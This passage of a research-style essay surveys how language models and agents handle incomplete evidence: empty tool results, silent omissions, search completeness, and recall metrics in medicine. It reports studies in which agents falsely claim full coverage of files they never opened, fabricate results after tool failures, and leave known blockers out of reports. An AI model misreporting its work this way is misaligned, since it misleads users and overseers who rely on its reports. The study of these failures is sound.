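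A search tool could instead state its coverage, for example by reporting that it returned the top 20 of 340 matches. The gap between results for explicit and implied wording in Min and colleagues' tests suggests that this would help much more than giving the source a name that only hints at its coverage.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Min and colleagues tested fairly small models, and neither benchmark included the best ones available by the end of 2026. ClosureBench's items also come from templates, so they vary much less than real requests. Newer tests cover stronger models but measure slightly different things.

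*EarthRecord* (2026) asks agents about changes to the land over four decades of satellite images, and always allows the answer "insufficient evidence". In the 36 runs where that was correct, GPT-6 Astra gave it every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each gave it 35 times. On questions about recognising something in the images, where a better answer existed, Opus still answered "insufficient evidence" in 4% of runs, GPT-6 Sol in 5%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 30% and Astra in 39%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra could recognise a real lack of evidence, but when they wrongly reported one, they had usually made only two or three tool calls, mostly without viewing an image.

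In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, abstention depended far more on the model than on whether the correct answer was among the options. When it was, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 for Astra and for Claude Fable 5.1.

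An agent that searches a collection itself can judge completeness more simply, by keeping track of what it has read. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every relevant document in collections such as medical papers and legal passages. Each agent did 100 runs on random halves of ten collections.

| Agent | Share of relevant documents found | Text processed, relative to the collection's size |
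|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 63% | 0.06 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 70% | 0.08 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 82% | 2.56 times |

All three agents were good at judging documents one by one, with F1 scores of at least 92.9% on a balanced sample of 100. The OpenAI agents missed many documents because they never read them. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to find contradictions in a full collection of 290,956 short texts, it read a sample, wrote matching rules and ran them over the rest, leaving about 99% of the texts unread. Opus divided most collections among dozens of helper agents, which found more but cost nearly nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol.

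In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the final message contained no warning that the search was not exhaustive. Up to 40 of those runs used two collections small enough for a model to read in full, so a warning may have been unnecessary. In 72 of its 100 runs, Opus stated that its results might be incomplete, and in 27 others it mentioned a lesser limitation.

Silent omission therefore occurs in some of the strongest available models. The cause differs from MYCIN's, because these agents had access to every relevant document but didn't open most of them.

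Asking agents to describe their coverage doesn't reliably reveal gaps in it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to read in full and to describe the scope of their reviews. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete and claimed full coverage in 39 of those 53. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

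### Supplying the missing premises

A system can also respond to incomplete evidence by filling the gap. *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning* (Mo, Zhou and colleagues, ICML, 2026) describes a method called OpenIKLR. In the paper's example, the only fact given is that a nail is made of iron, and the question is whether the nail can conduct electricity.

1. A language model translates the fact and the question into formal logic.
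2. A theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion. It fails, because nothing connects iron with electricity.
3. The model proposes as few missing premises as it can. It first suggests that iron conducts electricity, but the prover still fails. The model then adds that objects conduct electricity if they are made of conductive material, and the proof succeeds.
4. The model checks the new premises against what it learned in training. If they pass, the system answers "true".

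The system makes up to four attempts. If the prover keeps succeeding but the premises keep failing the fact check, the system answers "false". In the remaining cases, it falls back on the model's ordinary step-by-step answer.

To test this, Mo and colleagues took existing logic problems and removed premises that GPT-4.1 had identified as common knowledge. On the version of the Multi-LogiEval benchmark in which 90% of problems were missing such premises, GPT-5's accuracy was 52% when it answered directly, 67% with the method, and 41% or less with retrieval. GPT-4.1 classified 69% of the retrieved statements as neither necessary nor sufficient for the proof.

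Accuracy alone doesn't show how many false conclusions a model accepted as true. The published accuracy, recall and F1 scores are consistent with a test set of 575 true conclusions and 124 false ones, and with these totals we can calculate how many of each a model accepted as true. Each arrow runs from the result of answering directly to the result of using the method.

| Model | True conclusions accepted (of 575) | False conclusions accepted (of 124) |
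|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 252 → 416 | 10 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 193 → 399 | 23 → 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 243 → 420 | 22 → 74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 242 → 417 | 13 → 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 162 → 380 | 25 → 68 |

With the method, GPT-5 accepted 164 more true conclusions, but the share of false conclusions it accepted rose from 8% to 58%. This change raises its score because most of the conclusions in the test are true. A program that answered "true" to everything would score 82%, higher than any system in the table.

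Errors in translating the text into logic, rather than invented premises, caused 79% of the failures that Mo and colleagues inspected. But the method can still lead to invented premises, because it searches for premises that would prove the conclusion and not for ones that would refute it. The prover does not check whether premises are true, and 80% of the problems that passed it in the first round then failed the fact check. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that false premises will pass the fact check. If the check wrongly passed one false set of premises in five, four independent attempts with false premises would let at least one set through 59% of the time.

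An invented premise can also mislead another model that receives it as evidence. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), models received fabricated evidence about unanswerable questions on cryptocurrency, sports and weather. When given the most fabricated evidence, GPT-5.4 committed to an answer in all 72 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 86% and Grok 4.3 in 11%.

Filling gaps from training makes most sense for general knowledge, such as whether iron conducts electricity. Training data can't show whether somebody approved the release of Service F this morning. But the premise "Service F has deployment approval" would complete the proof, and a fact check based on general knowledge would have nothing to compare it with.

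## Empty tool results and unreported obstacles

A model has to look up whether somebody approved Service F this morning, and a lookup can return nothing. Suppose an AI agent on a company's support desk searches the customer database for an active customer called Katherine Osei. The tool reports success and returns an empty list.

### Six meanings of an empty list

| What may have happened | What the tool would have to return to show it |
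|---|---|
| The company has no such customer | Confirmation that the search covered every customer record |
| Her record is under "Catherine" | The query as the tool ran it, and any similar names |
| Her account is closed, and the agent asked only for active ones | The number of matches without that filter |
| The agent's login can't see customers in her region | Which records the login can see |
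| The search timed out, and the software returned an empty list instead of an error | Whether the search finished |
| She signed up an hour ago, and the search index updates at night | The time of the last update |

The bare list looks the same in all six cases, but only the first justifies the answer that the company has no such customer.

How often that answer is wrong depends, as with the drug table, on how likely a match was beforehand. Nearly everyone who contacts a support desk is a customer. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 callers have a record and 20 don't, and that the search misses 3% of those records. It then returns about 49 empty lists, and about 29 of them are for callers who have a record, so the answer is wrong in about 60% of these cases.

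A more useful reply to the same query might look like this:

```
Search:          finished, all records in scope read
Query as run:    name "Katherine Osei", status "active"
Matches:         0
Without filter:  0
Similar names:   1 (Catherine Osei, active)
Scope:           customers in Europe (login cannot see other regions)
Current to:      3 December 2026, 02:00
Complete for:    European customer records saved by that time
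```

The agent can now conclude that no European customer had exactly that name on record at 2 a.m. It should ask about the spelling before concluding anything else. The reply rules out the time-out and the narrow filter as causes, but the customer may still live in another region or have signed up after 2 a.m. The reply doesn't reveal whether the hidden regions contain a match, which matters when the existence of a record is confidential. The Internet Softbot stored similar information about what its commands covered, but here the tool supplies it.

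Even then, if a clerk never entered Osei, the tool could not detect the omission, and the "complete for" line would be true only of what was recorded.

Showing users the query as it ran also helps, because they rarely see it. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a study of agents that fill in a tool's parameters wrongly, notes that most of the information for the parameters comes from the user's request, but the user usually can't see the agent's internal workings. Osei can check the spelling of her name, but she doesn't know that the agent added the word "active". The study also recommends that tools return well-organised results in a uniform style.

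Without a label, a model can only guess whether a source is complete. Models can misuse even a clear label, as some did in ClosureBench when the prompt marked one source complete and another partial.

### Faults that look like success

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools that agents use, defines a failure as silent when the call appears to succeed, the returned information is not good enough for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the user or agent downstream. In what the audit calls "silent amplification", a limitation that does little harm in the tool itself can become a serious error once an agent reads partial output as complete evidence.

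*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly distinguishes signalled failures, such as a time-out or an error code, from unsignalled ones, where the status looks like success but the content is null, empty, cut short or corrupted. In its experiments, which forced the model to call a tool, this distinction accounted for almost all the variation in how models behaved. Under the study's standard, a reliable model reports that retrieval failed whenever the returned content isn't valid and usable for the question. An empty list is hard to classify under this standard because it can be a valid answer, and a model that reported every empty list as a failure would be under-closing.

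*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) added faults to the tools of a standard benchmark whose tasks include managing files, booking travel and trading shares. Six models ran 24 tasks repeatedly, for 1,920 runs in total. Most runs had one fault, which occurred only once and usually early on. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a time-out, a tool that had disappeared, and a parameter that seemed to have been renamed. The fourth kind returned a plausible but wrong result, with a number changed by 20% to 60%, an item dropped from a list or a field replaced.

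| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault added | 26.8% |

The bottom row helps interpret the middle one, because these tasks produce errors such as failed logins, and agents often mention a problem even when nobody has tampered with anything. If they would have mentioned one in 26.8% of the corrupted runs anyway, only about 44% of the remaining runs contain a reaction to the wrong value.

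The agent probably couldn't have caught some of those values just by reading them. A share price that is 20% too high can look plausible, and a list of four bookings looks complete to an agent that doesn't know there should be five. To catch these errors, the agent would have had to call the tool again, which would have returned the correct result because each fault occurred only once.

Kraishan also compared three ordinary models with sibling versions that reason at length before acting. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered no better. Telling the agent in the prompt to check each result made no difference to detection. An earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, found that a short warning helped, but that experiment asked models to accept or reject a single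 output. Models probably notice errors more easily when checking for them is the whole task.

These percentages describe what the agent wrote directly after the fault. An agent could notice a problem then and still leave it out of its final answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) looks at the end of the run. It rejects simulated file systems and canned error messages because they produce neither the faults nor the known correct answers that such a test needs. Of the runs with a fault, agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68%. Another 6% to 26% ended in confident fabrication, where the agent asserted a specific result it had never obtained.

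When the fault returned partial data, fabrication rose to as much as 38%. Hard denials, such as refused access, mostly led to honest reports of failure. When MYCIN had only part of the evidence, it left things out. An agent may do that too, but unlike the expert systems, it may also make up the rest.

The figures on fabrication are more reliable than those on noticing. Two AI judges agreed almost perfectly when they compared final answers with the known truth (0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but their agreement fell to 0.58 when they sorted the same runs into types of behaviour. Kraishan's judge, which also had to interpret what agents wrote, scored 0.69 for agreement with a human.

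### Leaving out the obstacle

If the search for Osei times out and the agent replies "We have no customer by that name", its answer is wrong and omits the fact that the search never finished. Mentioning the time-out would have turned the false negative into an abstention.

An agent may be unable to detect an omission about the world, such as a customer nobody entered, whereas an omission about the work leaves out something already in the agent's record of the task. MYCIN made the second kind in the cryptococcus session, when it didn't mention the organism it couldn't identify until the expert had rejected its diagnosis.

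In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On most other alignment tests, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

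The safety overview discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes the obstacles as "known". That may explain why instructions worked here and not in Kraishan's experiment. An agent that has already run into a missing file only has to report it, whereas checking every result means finding errors that have left no sign.

OpenAI treats such omissions as a matter of honesty. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". An unreported obstacle has the same effect on the report's reader whether the agent concealed it or forgot to mention it.

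The rate may also be higher in ordinary use than in the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, partly for this reason.

Part of the remedy needs no judgement from the model. Ordinary software could attach every failed call in the tool log to the final answer. This would catch the missing file and any time-out that the tool reported as a time-out, but not the time-out that came back as an empty list, because the log records that call as a success. It would also attach many harmless errors that the agent had already dealt with, and readers would soon learn to skip them.

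### When one answer has enough evidence

In longer searches, an agent must decide when to stop. An agent searching for a single answer can stop when its evidence is sufficient. In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, Zhang and Sun (2026) propose establishing this by logic instead of by a model's overall impression. Their system, CERTIFY, works in five steps.

1. A language model that sees only the question breaks it into single facts. To say which of two films came out first, the system needs the release date of each, and then a comparison.
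2. The system searches for one fact at a time and puts earlier answers into later queries. For "When did X's mother die?", it first finds out who the mother was.
3. A model judges whether each passage states the required fact. A further check looks for passages about the wrong person or film, since these cause most false matches. Often the wrong one has a similar name.
4. A program starts from the facts found and applies the if-then requirements until nothing new follows. This step uses no language model.
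5. If the answer is among the results, the system gives it along with a certificate, which consists of the derivation and a set of passages from which none can be removed. Otherwise, it abstains and names the missing fact.

The result of the fourth step is called a Horn closure, because each requirement is a Horn clause of the kind in Reiter's consistency proof. If *S* is the set of facts that the passages state and *E* the set of requirements, the closure Cl(*S*, *E*) is the smallest set that contains *S* and also contains the conclusion of every requirement in *E* whose conditions it contains. The evidence is sufficient when

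answer ∈ Cl(*S*, *E*)

where ∈ means "is a member of". An expert system reasoning forwards from its facts makes the same calculation. The conjunction is what a looser check can miss, because a page that names both films and gives one date looks very relevant.

To test the system, Zhang and Sun made an unanswerable version of each question. They deleted the passages that stated one required fact, then searched the rest of the collection for other passages that stated it and deleted those too. They also dropped questions that their models could answer from memory. The table gives results for two sets of questions that require combining several facts. All the methods used the same 8-billion-parameter model except Search-R1, which is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search.

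| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA: answerable, right | Twins answered | MuSiQue: answerable, right | Twins answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, five passages | 23% | 33% | 16% | 21% |
| Repeated search | 47% | 83% | 32% | 67% |
| Search-R1 | 67% | 90% | 46% | 82% |
| CERTIFY | 66% | 8% | 28% | 8% |

Any answer to a twin lacks evidence. Search-R1 answered 90% of the twins in the first set and gave the original correct answer to only 18% of them.

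On 2WikiMultiHopQA, CERTIFY nearly eliminated unsupported answers with almost no loss of correct ones. On MuSiQue, it showed a clear trade-off like the one in expert systems. Compared with Search-R1, it reduced unsupported answers from 82% to 8%, but correct answers also fell from 46% to 28%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the evidence is missing. CERTIFY makes more correct decisions than Search-R1 once 19% of questions are unanswerable on MuSiQue, and once 1% are on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

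The omissions are at least disclosed. In the cases Zhang and Sun could trace, CERTIFY identified the deleted fact 88% of the time, compared with 48% for a random choice among the requirements. Someone who learns that only the second film's date is missing knows what to look up.

The logical guarantee holds only if the search retrieves the right passages and the model correctly breaks up the question and reads the passages. When CERTIFY had to search 21 million Wikipedia passages, its decisions on MuSiQue were right 50% of the time, the same as a system that always abstained. A simpler method did equally well on the smaller collections. It let Search-R1 search, then kept the answer only if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the retrieved passages sufficient. CERTIFY also needs 17 to 22 model calls per question, while Search-R1 needs about four.

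### When a list is complete

CERTIFY's certificate covers one answer and can't show that a list is complete. Once the evidence for an answer is sufficient, more passages never make it insufficient, although they may contain a rival answer worth considering. But a single further document can refute the claim that a list is complete. Certifying a list in the same way would mean adding a statement of completeness to the required facts, for example that a register includes every licensed clinic in the city. The agent could then search for that statement as it would for any other fact.

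Without such a statement, an agent can reasonably say it has found everything if it has read all of a source whose scope covers the question, or if a reliable count matches the length of its list. Running out of new results is a much weaker reason to say so, because repeated searches with similar wording tend to return the same pages, and the top-k cut leaves out the same ones each time.

An agent can estimate how many results it has missed by running two searches that really are different. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one search finds 24 clinics, another finds 20, and 16 are in both. The second search found two thirds of the first one's clinics, so its 20 are probably about two thirds of all the clinics, which makes the total about 30. The agent has found 28 different clinics and can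 report that it is probably missing about two. The estimate would still be 30 if there were ten more clinics that neither search could find because they have no website. Like ONCOCIN's rule checker, the method measures gaps only within what the searches could reach.

Current agents fall well short of producing complete lists. The best agent in the MExAS tests found only 82% of the relevant documents on average, and the chance of finding all of them is far lower. If an agent finds each item independently 82% of the time, it finds all of a 20-item list in about 2% of attempts. At 95% per item it would find the full list 36% of the time, and at 99% it would still miss something in nearly one list out of five. Items are not independent, since an agent that finds one clinic on a page will find the others listed there, so some lists will be complete more often than this, but a high average recall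 still doesn't justify claiming that a list is complete.

### Searching again

Unlike MYCIN, which had one knowledge base and no way to consult another, an agent doesn't have to accept an empty result. It can correct a misspelled query, drop a filter or try a different source.

Agents do this to some extent. In up to 22% of Kraishan's runs with a fault, the agent called the same tool at least three times in a row, and it rarely repeated the exact request. After a time-out or a renamed parameter, task outcomes differed from those in ordinary runs by about as much as ordinary runs differ from one another. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Training can also help. Kraishan cites PALADIN, which trained agents on failed calls and raised their recovery rate from 24% to 90%.

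However, PALADIN's faults were execution errors, which give an agent a reason to try again. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, fabrication happens when the agent accepts faulty data before any retry. Another study that Kraishan cites, ToolMaze, gave agents alternative tools for the same task. Recovery fell most when the failure was implicit, since an agent that sees nothing wrong with the first tool's output has little reason to try another.

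More searching also made agents less likely to admit that they could not answer. In Zhang and Sun's tests, moving from one search to repeated search doubled the share of right answers on both sets of questions, but it also raised the share of unanswerable twins that the system answered, from 33% to 83% on one set and from 21% to 67% on the other. Repeated searching gathers more text on the subject whether or not the missing fact exists, and earlier retrieval experiments suggested that extra text makes a model more confident.

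Stronger models handle this much better. The next table gives the share of correct decisions, which means answering an answerable question correctly or declining an unanswerable one.

| Model | Repeated search: 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | CERTIFY: 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 32% | 79% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 47% | 81% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 63% | 84% | 65% |

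With DeepSeek, ordinary repeated search came within two points of CERTIFY on MuSiQue. The DeepSeek row leaves out questions the model could answer from memory, so the rows aren't exactly comparable, but the improvement is too large for this exclusion to explain much of it. The most capable agents of late 2026 may need less outside help to decide when a single answer has enough support.

The evidence on lists is less encouraging. In MExAS, Claude Opus 5.5 processed more than 30 times as much text as GPT-6 Astra, relative to the size of the collections, but its recall was only 12 percentage points higher. Searching again recovers some of what the first search missed, but it costs more than most users would pay for a routine question.

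## Why omissions escape users and scores

The reader of a list of 28 clinics can check each one. If the agent invented a clinic, a phone call will probably reveal it. But if the agent missed two clinics, nothing on the list shows that they are missing. The reader would need a second list to find them, and someone who already had a complete list would have had little reason to ask the agent.

For the same reason, a lawyer can look up an invented case but not one that a research tool left out.

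Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, using language models as reviewers. They added a wrong item to some answer keys and removed a right item from others. The models caught 30% of the additions and 9% of the omissions, after correction for false alarms on clean keys, and the rate for omissions could be zero within its margin of error. A reviewer who only strikes out wrong items also leaves every omission in place, and creates a new one whenever they strike out a right item by mistake.

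### When a warning doesn't come

McCarthy thought MYCIN could do reasonably well if its user was a physician who understood its limits. Experiments with other aids suggest that people become less watchful when they use one, even if they know it can fail.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored it. The 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and to press a button at each of 100 events. For half of them, the computer announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. These students knew that the computer could fail and that the gauges were always right. Skitka, in *Automation*, the project's report to NASA, gives the averages:

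| | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events it didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The computer improved the students' overall performance but made them far worse on the events it missed. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would think the computer was simply a good aid.

The students followed wrong instructions in 65% of cases, even more often than they missed unannounced events, although a glance at the instruments would have exposed the error. Aviation Today (2000) describes a related study in which professional pilots were no more careful. Nearly all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough evidence of a fire.

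But training helped with only one of the two errors. In a second experiment, Skitka told some students about both kinds of mistake and how to avoid them. They followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed as many unannounced events. Adding a second crew member didn't help either. Students can check an instruction by looking at one gauge, but to catch unannounced events they have to keep watching all of them.

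In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested a case closer to the drug table. They had 120 medical students in their last two years of study prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The students missed it in 49% of cases when they had no alerts, 8% when the software correctly flagged the drug, and 78% when the software failed to flag it. They could open a drug reference with one click and had been told to double-check. In the cases where the software missed the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alarm about a safe one. Some students may have taken the false alarm for the error and stopped looking, so the missing alert alone may not account for the whole 78%.

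If alerts came from a table that lists 80% of dangerous interactions, and prescribers behaved like these students, they would miss about 22% of the dangerous prescriptions (0.8 × 8.3% + 0.2 × 77.8%), less than half of what they would miss without alerts. But 70% of those misses would involve the 20% of interactions that the table lacks.

### Physicians who work with language models

Physicians may notice omissions better when they know what an answer should contain. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address them. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports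 that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, catching a quarter to a third of each.

That comparison is rough because it rests on only four flawed drafts, but it does count against the idea that omissions are always harder to see. A physician who reads a patient's message already has some idea, independent of the draft, of what the reply should cover, while the patient who receives the reply usually does not.

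Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, ran a randomised trial in which 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that doctors had referred to specialists. The physicians scored higher when they could consult GPT-5.4, but they often left out appropriate steps even though they could see that it had recommended them. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's, since the physicians and the model each found things that the other had missed.

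### Eight correct claims out of eight

Suppose again that 20 of a hospital pharmacy's drugs need a lower dose in patients with kidney disease. One model names eight drugs, all correctly. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 100%. Its recall, the share of the 20 drugs that it names, is 40%. A second model names 20 drugs and gets 18 right, so its precision and recall are both 90%. A test that scores only precision ranks the first model higher.

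Early tests of long answers worked largely in this way. FActScore, from 2023, splits a biography into short claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. In 2024 the LongFact benchmark added a kind of recall through a score called F1@K. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, and *K* is the number of supported claims it should have, then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

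recall = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With *K* set to 20, the first model scores 57% and the second 90%, which is the right order. But *K* isn't based on the question. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that LongFact set it to the median number of claims a group of models produced. The formula also ignores which facts an answer contains, so 20 true statements about only three of the drugs would count as full recall.

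To measure what an answer leaves out, a tester needs a reference list of the facts it should contain. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of those facts that the answer's claims cover, and notes that covering one fact may take several claims together. Eight claims can form 255 combinations and 40 can form more than a trillion, so trying every combination is impractical when an answer makes many claims.

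Jafari and colleagues build the reference list automatically. Their system retrieves documents on the question, extracts short facts from them and removes duplicates. A language model then rates each fact for relevance to the question and importance to the topic. Jafari and colleagues tested six models, most of them small and all now old. Every model had lower recall than precision on biographies and a set of general questions, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact's questions.

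Longer answers weren't much more complete. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced about eight claims for every reference fact and covered 44% of the facts, while GPT-4o mini produced about five and covered 43%, with higher precision.

These scores have closed-world problems too. The retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted the largest group of claims, and each of these claims lowered precision even if it was true. A fact missing from both the documents and the answer didn't affect recall.

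### Clinical notes and medical advice

Medical studies often count both hallucinations and omissions in the same text. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that language models had written from consultations. They found that 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The AI company Respan reports that 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

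A single hallucination was therefore more likely to be major, but major omissions may still have outnumbered major hallucinations. They did if the transcripts had at least 13% more sentences than the notes made from them, and transcripts normally have many more. Asgari and colleagues also improved the prompts and workflows until major errors fell below published rates for human note-takers.

Three other audits of AI-written notes, which Fox and colleagues cite, found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

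Errors in models' medical advice are also mostly omissions. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, updated in 2026, uses 100 specialist referrals and 1,000 variants of them. Following a model's advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Four commercial tools that answer from retrieved medical sources had the lowest rates of severe error. Since most severe errors were omissions, these tools probably made fewer serious omissions than the general-purpose models, the opposite of what the comparison with expert systems predicts. But their makers had also tailored them to medical advice in other ways, so retrieval may not be the reason.

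*IatroBench* (2026) scored six models for harm from what they said and harm from what they left out. The second score was higher for all six. For GPT-5.2 the scores were 0.09 and 1.13, and for Claude Opus 0.16 and 0.79. One might suspect that training these models to avoid harmful statements had made them leave more out, but Opus had the lowest omission score of the six. (An Opus model also did the grading, which may have favoured it.)

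A system can also reduce both errors at once. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, dividing the work among several agents lowered the average hallucination rate from 34% to 21% and the omission rate from 39% to 25%.

### Finding what someone removed

Checking for omissions takes so much human effort that developers often give the job to another language model. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests a very simple version of the task. It gives models a poem, number sequence or code change, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and asks which lines were removed.

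The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, with 95% on number sequences but only 31% on code. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines into poems instead of removing them, three models found nearly all of the additions, though they had scored between 30% and 74% on removed lines. Scores rose by about 36% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. Fu and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard to detect because a model's attention mechanism links pieces of text, and a gap provides no text to link to.

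The models in these tests are now old, and in June 2026 the top four on the benchmark's website, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, were still from 2025. An agent that can run code could also solve the task with a file-comparison program.

Newer models have similar trouble with pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images edited to remove an essential part of an object, asking whether the part was visible. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered that it was not visible in 47% of the images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 70%, compared with 98% for human annotators. Each model was right about at least 94% of the unedited images. When the models were wrong about an edited image, they more often called the missing part clearly visible than hard to see.

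A file-comparison program can't check clinical notes, because a note rewords the conversation it summarises. Fox and colleagues, whose company evaluates AI systems, built 500 pairs of notes in which one note was correct and the other had a single error. They tried eight prompts for scoring the notes with a model. With the best prompts, the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, and in 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. When the model was given only one note at a time, as it would be in a clinic, none of the eight prompts usefully separated notes with omissions from correct ones.

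Rewording the question and taking several votes made little difference, but splitting the task into two steps helped. The model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks the note for each one, so it has something definite to look for. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference when they showed models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged one word at a time and 0.48 when it had to write out all the matching words at once. That gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.1 when it had time to reason.

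Fox and colleagues tested two versions of the method. The better one caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of perfect ones. If 30% of a clinic's notes have omissions, a note that passes this check still has a 22% chance of having one. The method also needs a transcript of everything the doctor and patient said, and a question about drug interactions has no such complete record.

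### Which omissions matter

A summary that left nothing out would be as long as the original, so many omissions are good editing. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can properly leave out some of what a transcript establishes. The number of omissions a study reports therefore depends heavily on what it counts as an omission.

| Study | What counts as an omission | How the study allows for importance |
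|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Something in the consultation that is missing from the note | Clinicians rate it major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment |
| Fox and colleagues | A fact that the transcript establishes and the note doesn't record | Two models grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the lower grade stands |
| Wu and colleagues | A step that physicians rated at least 7 out of 9 for appropriateness | An omission is severe only if all three raters agree |
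| Jafari and colleagues | A fact in the retrieved documents that the answer doesn't cover | A model rates relevance and importance from 1 to 5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Any removed line | None |

Weighting facts by importance can change a score greatly. If the eight drugs that the first model named each have a weight of 1 and the other twelve each have a weight of 0.25, its recall rises from 40% to 73% (8/11). If the weights are swapped, its recall is 14% (2/14).

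Raters also have to agree on what is important. When two models graded the same clinical details for Fox and colleagues without written criteria, their agreement score was 0.18, barely better than chance. A different pair that was given criteria scored 0.66.

Wu and colleagues say their automatic grader was strict and often counted a step as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors and models may have left out because mentioning them didn't seem required. The 80% figure may therefore overstate the share of severe errors that were real omissions. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, also found that individual errors had little potential for harm on average.

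But the prompts that Fox and colleagues tested did poorly even when the missing fact was critical, so that leaving it out could not count as good editing. With the best prompt, the flawed note got the lower score only 68% of the time.

Recall also doesn't increase when a model says its answer is incomplete. If the first model had added that other drugs in the pharmacy might need a lower dose too, the doctor would have known to keep looking, but the model's recall would still have been 40%.
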